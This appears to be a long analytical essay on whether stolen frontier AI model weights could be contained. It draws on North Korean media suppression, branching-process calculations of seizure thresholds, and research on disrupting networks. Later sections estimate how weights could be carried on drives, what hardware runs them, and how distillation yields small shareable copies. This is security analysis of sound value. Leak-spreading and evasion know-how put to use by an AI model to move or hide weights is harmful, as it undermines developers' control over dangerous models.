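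Particular titles are more useful. Some of UMG's respondents had seen *Squid Game*, which came out in September 2021, so new material was still getting in during the second year of the border closure. The series that the two men in Pyongsong were watching first aired in South Korea in August 2025 and reached their city, well inside North Korea, within ten months.

### The 2020 law and the searches

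Before December 2020, three articles of the criminal code dealt with foreign media, and the maximum penalty was correctional labour. The Reactionary Ideology and Culture Rejection Law replaced these with 14 punishment clauses. Daily NK's *Suppressing Foreign Influence* (2024) lists the maximum penalties: life imprisonment with labour for spreading South Korean culture, death for spreading the culture of "hostile" states, and ten years' labour for spreading other foreign culture. Anyone who fails to report an offence risks a short term of labour, and parents can be fined if a child's offence is blamed on how they raised the child.

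Watching or keeping a South Korean film carries five to ten years of labour, or more in severe cases, according to the text of the law quoted in 38 North's *Why do punishments differ when North Koreans are caught with foreign content?* (2026). Amnesty International's *North Korea* (2026) gives the range as five to 15 years. The death penalty is for the network's hubs, the people who organise group viewings or who bring in or distribute large amounts of material from hostile countries, which include South Korea.

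Small task forces enforce the law by searching homes without warrants and stopping people in the street to check their bags and phones. Of the 25 escapees Amnesty interviewed, 15 mentioned one such unit, the 109 Group. Daily NK surveyed 100 people still in the country, starting with a few informants who introduced others, and 38 said inspectors had targeted them under the law. Of the 38, 17 had been searched at home and 10 stopped in the street. Thirteen were arrested, 14 paid a bribe and 11 did neither. Not every case involved a film, since inspectors also stopped people for foreign-style clothes or a South Korean accent.

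Bribery on this scale makes the written penalties a poor guide to actual punishments. Escapees told Amnesty that getting someone out of serious trouble cost $5,000 to $10,000, several years' income for most families. One family paid $9,000 for a daughter's release, while three of her school friends, whose families couldn't pay, spent years in labour camps. The inspectors often watch the same dramas. "Everyone knows everyone watches, including those who do the crackdowns," said one woman who left in 2020. She added that even money and connections might not help during intensive campaigns.

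Other escapees told 38 North that the sentence also depends on the time of year and on whether the case reaches the central party. But those escapees left between 2012 and 2016, and Amnesty's most recent interviewee left in June 2020, so these accounts describe the system before the new law.

The best evidence on executions since then is Transitional Justice Working Group's *Mapping North Korea's Executions Before and After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026). It compares the 1,783 days before the border closed on 30 January 2020 with the 1,783 days after. Death-penalty cases in the combined category of foreign culture, religion and "superstition" rose from 4 to 14, and the number of people condemned rose from 7 to 38.

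These are minimum figures, and the sources changed between the two periods. Only seven of the group's 880 interviewees left after the closure, so the later cases come mostly from news outlets with contacts inside the country. Two of those outlets began work only in 2023, which could have raised the count. The increase is probably real, because better reporting alone wouldn't explain why murder cases fell from nine to five over the same period, but its size is uncertain.

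In September 2025 the UN human rights office reached a similar conclusion from more than 300 interviews with escapees. The BBC's *North Korea executing more people for sharing foreign films and TV* reports that the office found the state was using the death penalty more often. According to Global Issues' *DPR Korea* (2025), escapees told the UN that from 2020 the authorities had executed people for distributing unauthorised media, among other crimes. Witnesses also described such executions to Amnesty, which says it could not independently verify how widely the state uses the death penalty.

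Civicus Monitor's *North Korea* (2026), drawing on Daily NK, describes the public execution in late May of two university students in Haeju who had run a secret viewing club and passed videos to fellow students. They had also written notes criticising the government, so the videos may not have been the only reason for the sentence.

### What reduced the flow

In 2012, Kretchun and Kim expected the regime to keep cracking down but thought that "true retrenchment is not possible". By mid-2025, Martyn Williams, who studies North Korean technology at the Stimson Center, told the BBC that the state was "starting to gain the upper hand". Several things changed in between, and their dates help to separate them.

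Cuts in foreign funding began in 2025, so they can't explain any earlier decline. Their clearest effect was on broadcasting. 38 North's *The Importance of Foreign Information Access in North Korea* (2025) found that after cuts by the American and South Korean governments, radio programming aimed at the North fell by 85 per cent that year and television broadcasts ended. Smuggled drives can't fully replace radio. 38 North's *North Korea Has Scored a Major Victory in the Battle Against Information* (2025) points out that radio brings the day's news to the whole country without smuggling and leaves no trace for the police to find.

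The cuts also threatened the groups that send drives. In mid-2025 UMG was waiting to hear whether it would lose its funding permanently, and Human Rights Watch warned that UMG and Daily NK might have to close. That could mean fewer drives with news and political material, though traders who sell dramas for profit don't depend on grants.

The border closure came first and affected traders and activists alike. North Korea also built new electric fences along the Chinese border during the pandemic. 38 North says stricter border controls severely disrupted the smuggling of drives. There is no count of smuggled drives, but the number of North Koreans reaching South Korea gives some idea of how tight the border became. It fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021 and had recovered only to 223 by 2025. These figures understate the change, because most people who arrived after 2020 had left North Korea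 before the closure or had been working abroad.

The new law came ten months after the border closure, so the two overlapped for most of the period. They should have had somewhat different effects. A closed border makes new films scarce, but fear of punishment also gives friends a reason to stop lending each other old ones. Lee Kwang-baek, UMG's director, told the BBC that people used to sell foreign media openly in markets, and that buyers could now get it only from people they trusted. Kang Gyuri, who escaped by boat in 2023, said that she and her friends stopped discussing it with anyone they weren't close to. She also said she knew of more young people being executed over South Korean media.

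Punishment was probably the main reason people shared media with fewer others, and the border closure was probably the main reason less new material came in. The evidence doesn't show which mattered more. Scarcity may also have driven some sellers out of the markets, and fear of punishment must have deterred some smugglers.

Controls on devices are the hardest to assess. A phone that Daily NK got out of the country in late 2024 automatically replaced South Korean expressions with North Korean ones. 38 North's *Three things to read, from August 2025* relays a report that new computers in party and government offices don't support USB sticks or memory cards. Some tablets refuse files without an approved signature, and the state's Red Star operating system adds hidden marks that can help trace files. But these controls don't affect imported players that lack them. The authorities seem to know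 this, since Civicus reports that they have been making people register their DVD players. Some users also try to get around the controls. In 2026, seven students at a leading technical university were arrested for developing a way around the state's internet firewall to watch and distribute South Korean videos.

### The price, and what is left

North Korea has used extensive and harsh measures to achieve this reduction. The state lectures people about the law through workplaces, youth leagues and neighbourhood units, and 95 of Daily NK's 100 respondents had attended these lectures. It pays for patrols and task forces whose members take bribes from the people they catch. It has executed people, and it kept its border closed long after the pandemic emergency ended.

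In a 2024 report on the closing of the country, Human Rights Watch found that food and medicine had become harder to get, and that women, the main earners in many families, were among those hit hardest. Censorship explains only part of this harm, because the government also wanted to keep out the virus and China had restricted trade under UN sanctions. The flow of smuggled media fell partly because the border was closed to almost everything, and not only because the government policed the media.

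Even so, the films have not disappeared. Seoul Shinmun's *남조선 드라마 보지 말라더니* (2026) describes a training film the army made in about 2023 to warn soldiers off foreign media. The film is full of scenes from South Korean and American productions, which suggests that these had spread even among the troops.

Measured against the goals for containing a leaked model, North Korea has made public access to smuggled media much harder and has probably delayed the spread of new material, but it has not eliminated the copies. The people who still have access tend to have trusted contacts, and those with money or connections are more likely to escape punishment. A criminal group or foreign agency looking for stolen weights would have both trusted contacts and money. A government that copied only the milder North Korean measures might therefore deter curious downloaders without stopping the buyers it feared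 most.

The case also suggests that a state can suppress a file even when people want it. When Kretchun and Kim wrote, enforcement was irregular and fewer people seemed to be informing on each other. Those conditions changed, and the network shrank. A market seller might once have supplied a whole neighbourhood, but a cautious viewer now lends a drive to a cousin and perhaps one friend. Whether a film dies out or keeps spreading depends on how many further copies each holder makes before being reported or caught.

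## How copies multiply, and how much seizure it takes to stop them

Suppose each person who gets a smuggled film would copy it for five others, and the police intercept four of those five copies. On average one copy gets through, so the film only just keeps going. If the police seize slightly more copies, the film will die out, and if they seize slightly fewer, it can keep spreading for years. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and epidemiologists use it to study outbreaks. It can also be used to estimate roughly what share of copies would have to be seized to stop a film, or a leaked AI model, from spreading.

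### The threshold

Let m be the average number of copies each holder would pass on if nobody interfered, and s the share that the authorities intercept before the recipients can copy them again. The average number that get through is:

R = m(1 − s)

One original leads to an average of R × R new copies in the second round of copying, R × R × R in the third, and so on. If R is above 1 the numbers tend to grow, and if it is below 1 they shrink towards nothing. At exactly 1 the chain still dies out eventually, because sooner or later a run of bad luck ends it. (The exception is a chain in which everybody passes on exactly one copy every time, which would go on forever.) To be certain of ending the spread, the authorities therefore need R to be at most 1, which means:

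s ≥ 1 − 1/m

| Copies each holder would pass on (m) | Share the authorities must intercept | R if they intercept 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 95% | 2 |

Few police forces could hope to intercept 90 per cent of copies, and in the last row the number of new copies would still double every round if they did. So it can be more useful to lower m than to raise s. A North Korean who lends a drive only to a cousin and one friend has an m of about 2, and the police need to catch only half of such handovers to keep the number of new copies from growing.

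Seizures that fall short of the threshold can still slow the spread. If m is 5 and the authorities intercept 70 per cent, R is 1.5 and the file keeps spreading. But on average it takes 35 rounds before a single round produces a million new copies, compared with nine if nobody interferes. If each round takes a week, the delay is half a year.

When R is below 1, each copy in circulation leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, including itself. That is two copies if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If a government gets R down to 0.9 after a thousand people have the file, it should still expect about nine thousand more copies.

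The formula assumes that each holder does all their copying in one round and then drops out, that demand for the file stays constant, and that arrests make nobody more careful. Falling demand and greater caution can both help the authorities, but a forgotten copy can undo their work if someone later copies it.

### Why the first few copies are fragile

Even when R is above 1, a new chain often dies out by chance. Suppose the number of copies that get through from each holder follows a Poisson distribution, which arises when many people each have a small chance of asking for one. If the average is 1.5, about 22 per cent of holders pass on nothing, 33 per cent pass on one copy, 25 per cent pass on two and the rest pass on three or more.

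Call the probability that a line from one copy eventually dies out q. The line dies if every copy the first holder passes on starts a line that also dies. For two copies the chance of that is q × q, for three it is q × q × q, and averaging over the Poisson distribution gives:

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 1.5, the solution is about 0.42, so the line of copies descending from a single leaked copy has a 42 per cent chance of eventually dying out, even though the average holder passes on more than one. If five people in different places each start with a copy, the probability that all five lines die out is only about 0.013, provided the lines are independent. Five drives in the same office, which one raid could collect, are closer to a single copy.

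Real sharing is probably more uneven than a Poisson distribution, since a few people run shops and most lend to a friend or two. Epidemiologists see the same pattern in diseases that a few "superspreaders" pass on to many others. They measure it with a number called k, which is smaller when the spread is more uneven. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* (Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen, 2023) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for the virus that causes COVID-19.

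Uneven spreading makes early extinction much more likely. If each patient infects three others on average and k is 0.16, a new line of infection survives only 24 per cent of the time, according to a calculation in *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*. With Poisson spreading, it would survive about 94 per cent of the time. For a file with R = 1.5 and the same k, a single line dies out about 90 per cent of the time, and five independent lines all die out about 59 per cent of the time. Files could easily spread more or less unevenly than a virus, so these figures only show how much the 0.013 depends on the Poisson assumption.

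This is a good reason to act quickly. While only a few ordinary people hold the files, catching one or two of them may stop the spread. Simulations of criminal gangs show something similar. In *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015), the chance of eradicating a gang fell as it recruited faster, and the police either caught the leader early or never did. But a thief can skip the early stage by giving the files straight to a hub, or by posting them where thousands of people will see them on the first day.

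### Finding the last copy

Stopping growth is much easier than destroying every copy. Suppose 50 copies exist and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will find 45 on average, but all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). To have an even chance of finding them all, they would need a 98.6 per cent chance of finding each one.

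In practice the finds wouldn't be independent. One arrested holder might name all the others, which would improve the odds. But the last few copies probably belong to the most careful people, for whom 90 per cent is too optimistic.

Five leftover copies don't matter much as long as R stays below 1. But if the police relax and R goes back to 1.5, the chance that all five lines die out is only about 1.3 per cent under the Poisson assumption. Enforcement therefore has to continue for as long as anyone wants the file.

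Dormant copies make this harder still. In the formula, copying stops with a holder who passes on nothing, but a real drive can sit in a cupboard for three years until its owner loses a job or changes their mind about the risk, and shares the files. So a network can look inactive while somebody still has everything needed to restart it. A spy agency's copy can also do damage without ever being passed on.

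### Hubs and ordinary holders

Suppose that out of every 100 holders, 95 pass on one copy each and five are hubs that pass on 40 each. They make 295 copies, so m is 2.95. Catching five holders at random before they copy anything lowers R only to about 2.8, because most of them would have passed on just one copy. Catching the five hubs instead lowers R to 0.95, and the chain dies out. The police would have to catch about two-thirds of all holders at random to get the same result.

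Physicists found the same contrast when they deleted points from simulated networks. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási built two kinds of network, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In one, every point had roughly the same number of links, and in the other, a few hubs had a great many. After deleting points, they measured the average number of steps between points that could still reach each other.

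In the network with hubs, randomly removing 5 per cent of the points made no difference to this distance, but removing the most connected 5 per cent doubled it. The network broke into small fragments once about the most connected 18 per cent were gone. In the evenly linked network, removing the best-connected points had substantially the same effect as removing points at random. Networks of people who swap files by phone may also lack important hubs, in which case targeting the best-connected people would do little more to stop the copying than targeting people at random.

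A file can also spread despite some of this damage. If the distance doubles, the file takes longer to arrive but still arrives. Removing a hub doesn't affect copies that have already passed through it. Closing the three Cuban studios would have disrupted the package mainly because it needed new material every week.

### When someone takes the hub's place

The simulations by Albert and colleagues did not replace lost hubs, but a network that can reconnect itself holds together much better. *Simple and efficient self-healing strategy for damaged complex networks* (2015) describes a simulated hub-heavy network that normally broke up after losing its top 5 per cent of points. With a simple rule for forming new links, it survived until about 50 per cent were gone.

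*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) tracked Bitcoin payments on 31 illegal markets on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. It covered the markets' unexpected closures from 2013 to 2019. Trade fell only temporarily after each closure because users moved to other markets, usually the largest one or the one that shared the most users with the closed market. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) attributes this resilience mostly to buyers rather than sellers. Closing a market therefore does little lasting damage if the buyers remain and can find one another.

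Attacks on criminal hubs can even backfire. *Statistical physics of crime* (2014), a review, describes how Duijn and colleagues used Dutch police intelligence to model attempts to disrupt a cannabis-growing network. At best the attempts failed, and at worst they made the network more efficient. Duijn and colleagues concluded that intervention is likely to work only very early in a network's growth. *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025) gives the likely reason. When members looked for someone to replace a person who had been removed, they often linked up with people further away in the network, which shortened the average path between members.

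*The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) is the most detailed test. It used 14 months of records from a dark web drug market, covering 16,847 sales between 7,126 buyers and 169 vendors. Deleting only ten vendors from the fixed map of who had bought from whom cut off a fifth of the buyers. The researchers then built a simulation in which buyers could respond, and ran it 100 times for each of several attack strategies.

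When simulated buyers could respond, deleting the busiest 20 per cent of vendors had no significant effect on the number of sales, but deleting the busiest 40 per cent cut sales sharply. At the lowest level of effort, deleting the least active buyers or lowering vendors' ratings cut sales by about 13 per cent, more than deleting the busiest vendors did. After these attacks, users made fewer connections and dealt only with people they trusted.

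People who sell copied files should be easier to replace than drug dealers. A new cannabis ring has to find people with the right skills, but anyone who has bought a film already has a perfect copy to sell. A new seller still needs customers who know where to look, and perhaps the nerve to supply them. Few people in North Korea would want to take over from a market trader who had been shot, but where the penalty is a deleted account, someone else can open a new one the same day.

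Arrests can also lower the seizure rate the authorities need by making people more cautious. If m is 5 and the police intercept 60 per cent of copies, R is 2. If the arrests then frighten people into sharing with only two others, R falls to 0.8 at the same seizure rate and the chain dies out. But people who share only with trusted friends are also harder to catch. If the police now intercept only 40 per cent, R rises to 1.2 and the file spreads again, though more slowly and less visibly.

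### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers argued that nobody would ever suppress this kind of copying for good. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for any collection of networks through which people share digital files, including discs passed between friends. (The dark web is a much narrower thing.) They started from three assumptions:

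1. Some users will get any widely distributed file in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

So copy protection can't stop a popular file from spreading, because one expert who breaks it can supply everyone else. The engineers concluded that the "darknet-genie will not be put back into the bottle".

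They thought enforcement had some effect. They said a darknet needs ways to add files, pass them around and search for them, as well as storage and devices to play them on. Lawyers had done best against search. Legal threats drove the early music sites off the mainstream web. Napster, launched in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of them, so the courts could order it to block searches. As the index shrank, users left.

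A tiny fraction of the machines on Gnutella supplied most of the files, because most users downloaded without sharing anything. Gnutella's lack of a central index made it look safer, but the owners of those machines were not anonymous, so lawyers could find them.

If the courts closed every global service, Biddle and colleagues expected people to go back to sharing within small groups of friends. They thought this would work well for popular files, because most people belong to several groups and a few enthusiasts would carry files between them. Encryption would make the sharing hard to observe as long as nobody shared with strangers. The argument depends heavily on the links between groups. If the groups were isolated, they wrote, even weak copy protection would be highly effective, because someone in every group would have to break it. They called for measurements of how quickly files pass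 between groups, which is roughly what R and the length of a copying round describe.

The paper's first assumption often makes it a poor guide to leaked weights. The engineers meant it to cover films and songs sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and they explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. The weights of an unreleased model are an industrial secret, accessible to a few employees whom the developer knows. The argument starts to apply only once many people have the leaked files, so it supports pessimism about recovering a model that has spread, but not about guarding one or catching the first buyer.

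### What streaming has shown

Biddle and colleagues advised companies to compete with the darknet on "convenience and low cost" rather than add more protection. Music companies eventually did this through streaming, and music piracy has fallen a long way. According to MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026), visits to music piracy sites fell 40.3 per cent in 2025, to 8.4 billion. Piracy sites for television, whose programmes are scattered across competing subscriptions, still drew 83.4 billion visits. Visits to piracy sites for all media fell 14.2 per cent, to 185.6 billion.

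MUSO sells anti-piracy services, and it counts visits rather than files, though one visit to a torrent site can yield thousands of songs. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) also reports a fall, from 10.2 visits per internet user per month in 2023 to 9.2 in the latest data, but it gets its website figures from MUSO, so it isn't independent confirmation.

*Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) provides better evidence that streaming caused some of the decline. It compared Spotify's growth across countries with song sales and unpaid downloads, and estimated that every 47 additional streams replaced one unpaid download. Every 137 also replaced one paid download, so the industry's revenue barely changed. These estimates assume that Spotify's growth was unrelated to changes in people's appetite for music. When the paper compared individual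 artists instead, streaming and piracy rose together, probably because popular artists get more of both.

An experiment with films and television was less encouraging. In *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith (2017) worked with a telecoms company that gave ten premium channels free for 45 days to randomly chosen households that had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The households watched 4.6 per cent more television, but on average were just as likely as before to use BitTorrent. Only households whose tastes matched the free films cut back, by 18 per cent. The researchers estimated that the households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue as big as Netflix's US one.

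The participants already knew how to pirate, and 45 days is a short time to change a habit. Streaming may have done more to keep younger listeners from ever learning how. Even so, the experiment suggests that a good legal offer lowers m but leaves it well above zero.

The same would probably be true of a leaked AI model. If the developer sells cheap access to it, most people have no reason to download a terabyte of stolen files. But that access won't satisfy someone who wants a copy without filters or logs, and a company that has withheld a model as too dangerous has no legal version to offer. Demand will fall once somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model, and may jump when a smaller, quantised version of the leaked model appears.

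Biddle and colleagues also assumed that nearly everyone owned a device that could play the files. By 2002 home computers could play pirated songs, so anyone who received a song could use it and had friends who would want it. But there is little point in copying a frontier model for friends who can't run it.

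## Carrying a frontier model by hand, and running it

The largest open-weight models take up about one and a half times as much space as Cuba's weekly package. A seller in Havana who can copy the package overnight could copy one of these models too. The seller's customers need only a television with a USB port to watch the package, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars.

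### The size of the files

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the Chinese company had put its flagship model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page for the July version, lists the same number and adds that the weights use 4 bits each, which works out to 1.4 terabytes.

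The K3 files actually come to 1.54 terabytes, according to a user on Hugging Face. Most of the difference comes from the storage format, MXFP4, in which every 32 parameters share an extra 8-bit number that sets their scale. Each parameter therefore takes 4.25 bits on average, which brings the total to 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely.

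A model with fewer parameters can take up just as much space if each one has more bits. Take a model with 754 billion parameters, about the size of GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter:

754 billion × 2 bytes = 1.51 terabytes

At 4 bits per weight, the model would need about 377 gigabytes, not counting the scaling factors and other overhead. The table gives copying times at 1 gigabyte per second, which a good portable solid-state drive can reach, and at 100 megabytes per second, which is typical of a portable hard disk.

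| File | Size | At 1 GB/s | At 100 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 7 billion parameters at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 4 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 754 billion parameters at 4 bits | 377 GB | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Cuba's weekly package | 1 TB | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 754 billion parameters at 16 bits | 1.51 TB | 25 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.54 TB | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours |

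K3 fits on a 2-terabyte portable drive, an ordinary consumer product, but downloading it at 8 Mb/s, Cuba's average broadband speed, would take nearly 18 days, assuming no power cuts.

A model is in one respect harder to pass around than the package. Customers in Havana could copy only the series they liked, but a model's files normally work only as a complete set, so someone who runs out of space or loses one file can't use the rest. This is only a nuisance, because anyone with a full copy can supply what is missing.

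OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders can't say how many drives one would fill. K3.1 Pro gives a rough idea, since it comes close to them on some tests. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). In the Agent Arena ranking, it came first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, so the best closed models may well be larger. A model ten times the size of K3.1 Pro would still fit on eight 2-terabyte drives.

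### Hard drives to Malaysia

Companies already move model data by hand when a network is too slow or too restricted. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were taking data to a Malaysian data centre to train a model on advanced NVIDIA chips, which American export controls kept out of China. The Malaysian government said it was looking into the matter, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

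The Journal reported that the 60 drives contained 80 terabytes, or about 1.3 terabytes each. Many retellings instead put the load at 4.8 petabytes, or 4,800 terabytes, a figure that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* got by assuming that each drive held 80 terabytes. That isn't plausible, because the biggest hard disks on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes.

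Even the correct amount would have been slow to send. Over a 100 Mb/s connection, 80 terabytes takes 74 days.

The journey home is a better comparison for a leak. According to the Journal, the engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters. One drive would have been enough for the model, though they had needed 60 to take the training data out. The weights belonged to their employer, but a customs officer who opened the files would have had trouble telling them from stolen ones.

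### A delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI has also delivered weights by hand. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons lab in New Mexico, couldn't send secret research to the company's servers, so OpenAI brought its o3 model to them. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, said in BG2's podcast interview *Inside OpenAI Enterprise* that the company "literally had to bring the weights of the model physically" to the lab's Venado supercomputer, which has no internet connection. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* adds that the weights arrived under armed security in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases.

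Getting the files into the building was only part of the job. Wu said OpenAI's engineers did a lot of custom work to make the model run on the lab's hardware and internal network. A thief would have to get the model running without their help.

One installation then served many people. OpenAI had announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that Los Alamos would share Venado with two other labs, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Wu said that their scientists connect to it remotely. According to Vox, they use the model from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT, and demand was overwhelming from the start. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described Venado as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. The lab already had the machine and wanted to serve three institutions with it, so this doesn't mean that o3 needs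 a supercomputer.

After the delivery, OpenAI could see very little of what happened to its model. Wu said the scientists give the company feedback, but their usage records stay on the lab's own systems. OpenAI accepted this because it had chosen the customer and knew how well the lab guards its computers. Someone with leaked weights would have the same privacy, but OpenAI would not have chosen them.

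### Memory, speed and power

Running a model quickly requires enough fast memory to hold all of its weights. That memory is attached to the chips that do the calculations, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which are also called accelerators. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of it, so holding K3 would take 49 cards.

Even professional equipment can be too small. On K3's Hugging Face page, someone recommended servers with NVIDIA's H100 or A100 chips, and another user replied that a 1.54-terabyte model would not fit into 640 gigabytes, the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Three such servers linked together could hold the weights.

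K3 can run on a single server with NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. The K3 page on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists one such Dell server as compatible. Eight B300s have more than 2 terabytes of memory between them, which leaves some room for users' conversations after the weights are loaded. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, says K3 is too big for any single server, but that applies to older machines.

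According to Northflank, a cloud company, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3. Northflank takes this as advice for running a busy service, not as the minimum, since Moonshot hasn't published one. Moonshot recommends this many because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the parameters belong to separate groups called experts. Each layer that uses experts has 896 of them, and every token goes through 16, so the chips have to exchange data constantly to get each token to the right ones.

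This design makes the model cheaper to run but no easier to store. All 2.8 trillion parameters have to be available, though only 104 billion of them take part in producing any one token. At 4 bits each, those 104 billion take up 52 gigabytes, and the computer has to read them again for the next token. For a single user, that sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ bytes read per token

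| Where the weights are | Approximate reading speed | Shortest time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast solid-state drive in a home computer | 7 GB/s | 2 hours |
| Ordinary memory in a large server | 500 GB/s | 1.7 minutes |
| Eight B300 chips | 64,000 GB/s | 1 second |

A thousand tokens is about 750 words. K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a hard question might take 10,000 tokens, or about 20 hours on the home computer. The real figures would differ somewhat because a home computer can save time by keeping the most frequently used parameters in its own memory, while the eight chips lose time passing data to one another.

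The server in the middle row, which has enough ordinary memory to hold K3, might cost tens of thousands of dollars, far less than one with eight B300s. It would be too slow for a business with many customers, but a patient criminal or a small research group could tolerate that. Most individuals therefore couldn't get the hardware to run a model like K3, but some people outside the big companies could.

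Electricity is a smaller obstacle in most countries. A server with eight B300s draws about 14 kilowatts, which is too much for an ordinary wall socket but not for a small workshop. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for 24 hours costs about $50. The 64 chips Moonshot recommends would need eight such servers, more than 100 kilowatts and substantial cooling.

### Software and skill

The software for running an open-weight model is free. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Moonshot recommends three programs for running K3, including vLLM and SGLang. The K3.1 Pro page gives one command to install vLLM and another to start the model. A Linux server administrator could follow these instructions on a suitable machine, but splitting the model across several servers takes more specialised knowledge.

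Running K3 is this easy only because Moonshot published the design and programmers adapted the software to it. K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 use one method for relating tokens to each other and 24 use another. If a thief stole only the weights of a closed model, somebody would have to reconstruct details like these and write code for them. A thief who also copied the developer's code would avoid most of that work. A thief without the code could get help from other AI models, since Moonshot advertises K3 itself as good at optimising code for GPUs.

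### What quantisation and smaller models change

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest available value, which introduces small errors throughout the model. Developers can reduce the damage by applying the rounding during training, so that the model adjusts to it. Moonshot did this in the later stages of training K3.

Outsiders therefore gain less by quantising K3 themselves. A 4-bit version saves no space, as the Hugging Face user pointed out, because the published weights are already 4-bit. Some people have made smaller versions, but Thunder Compute says even these need several data-centre GPUs.

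K3 remains too large to run on a home computer. It would take up 700 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter and 350 at 1 bit. Fitting it into a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory would require less than 0.4 bits per parameter. Since it takes at least one bit to distinguish two values, someone would have to remove much of the model as well as round the remaining parameters.

What people could do with a terabyte of leaked weights therefore depends on how many bits the developer used to store each weight. At 16 bits, the model has 500 billion parameters, and a 2-bit version would take up 125 gigabytes. That version would barely fit on the same home computer, and its quality might be poor. At 4 bits, the model has 2 trillion parameters, and a 2-bit version would still take up 500 gigabytes. The compressed version that a company uses to serve customers is therefore easier for a thief to carry, but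 harder for other people to shrink further.

Distilling the leaked model is another way to get a smaller one, and the developer couldn't stop this by closing an account. Distillation takes money and skill, but only one group has to do it. People could then pass a 3.5-gigabyte file from phone to phone in minutes, as they do with songs.

A small model would lose a lot of the original's general ability, but it might keep more of one narrow skill if the people training it concentrated on that. So a developer estimating how long a leak will stay out of the public's hands has to consider how much of the most dangerous skills a small model could keep, as well as when home computers will be able to run the original.

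### One copy and many users

The table compares what people need in order to use different kinds of leaked file.

| Leaked file | What a person needs to use it | Who can use a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Film, about 2 GB | A phone, computer or television with a USB port | Nearly everyone who receives it |
| Small model, 3.5 GB | A recent phone or laptop with enough memory, and a free app | Many people who receive it |
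| Model with 754 billion parameters, 377 GB at 4 bits | A machine with at least 400 GB of memory | Companies, universities and a few enthusiasts |
| Kimi K3, 1.54 TB | A server with eight B300 chips, or a much slower one with ordinary memory | Companies, governments, and criminals or researchers with money |

问舟 notes a considerable gap between being able to download K3.1 Pro and being able to run it at home. But the table leaves out hosted services, which are how most people use AI. A person who can't run K3 can still use it over the internet on somebody else's computer.

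Parasail (2026), a hosting company, rents out access to K3 on its own servers. Moonshot does too, and according to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens a customer sends and $15 per million the model produces. At those prices, someone who asks 20 questions a day, with 1,000 tokens in each question and 2,000 in each reply, would pay 66 cents a day, or about $20 a month.

Renting a whole server costs far more. If eight B300s rent for $5 an hour each, a month costs $28,800. About 1,450 customers like the one above, paying Moonshot's prices, would cover that rent. Together they would need about 670 tokens per second on average, which one server could plausibly supply, though it would have difficulty keeping up if they all came online at once.

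Sharing is efficient because one reading of the weights can serve many people. If 1,000 users each ran K3 separately, each computer would have to read 52 gigabytes to produce one token, for a total of 52 terabytes. A server that handles all 1,000 requests together reads each expert once and applies it to every token that needs it. It reads at most the whole model, about 1.5 terabytes, which is less than a thirtieth as much.

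The saving is smaller with fewer users. Each token uses one in 56 of the experts in a layer. If tokens chose their experts independently and evenly, 100 simultaneous users would together need about 83 per cent of the experts. The server would then read roughly 1.2 terabytes, about a quarter of the 5.2 terabytes that separate computers would read. This is one reason large services can charge less than small ones.

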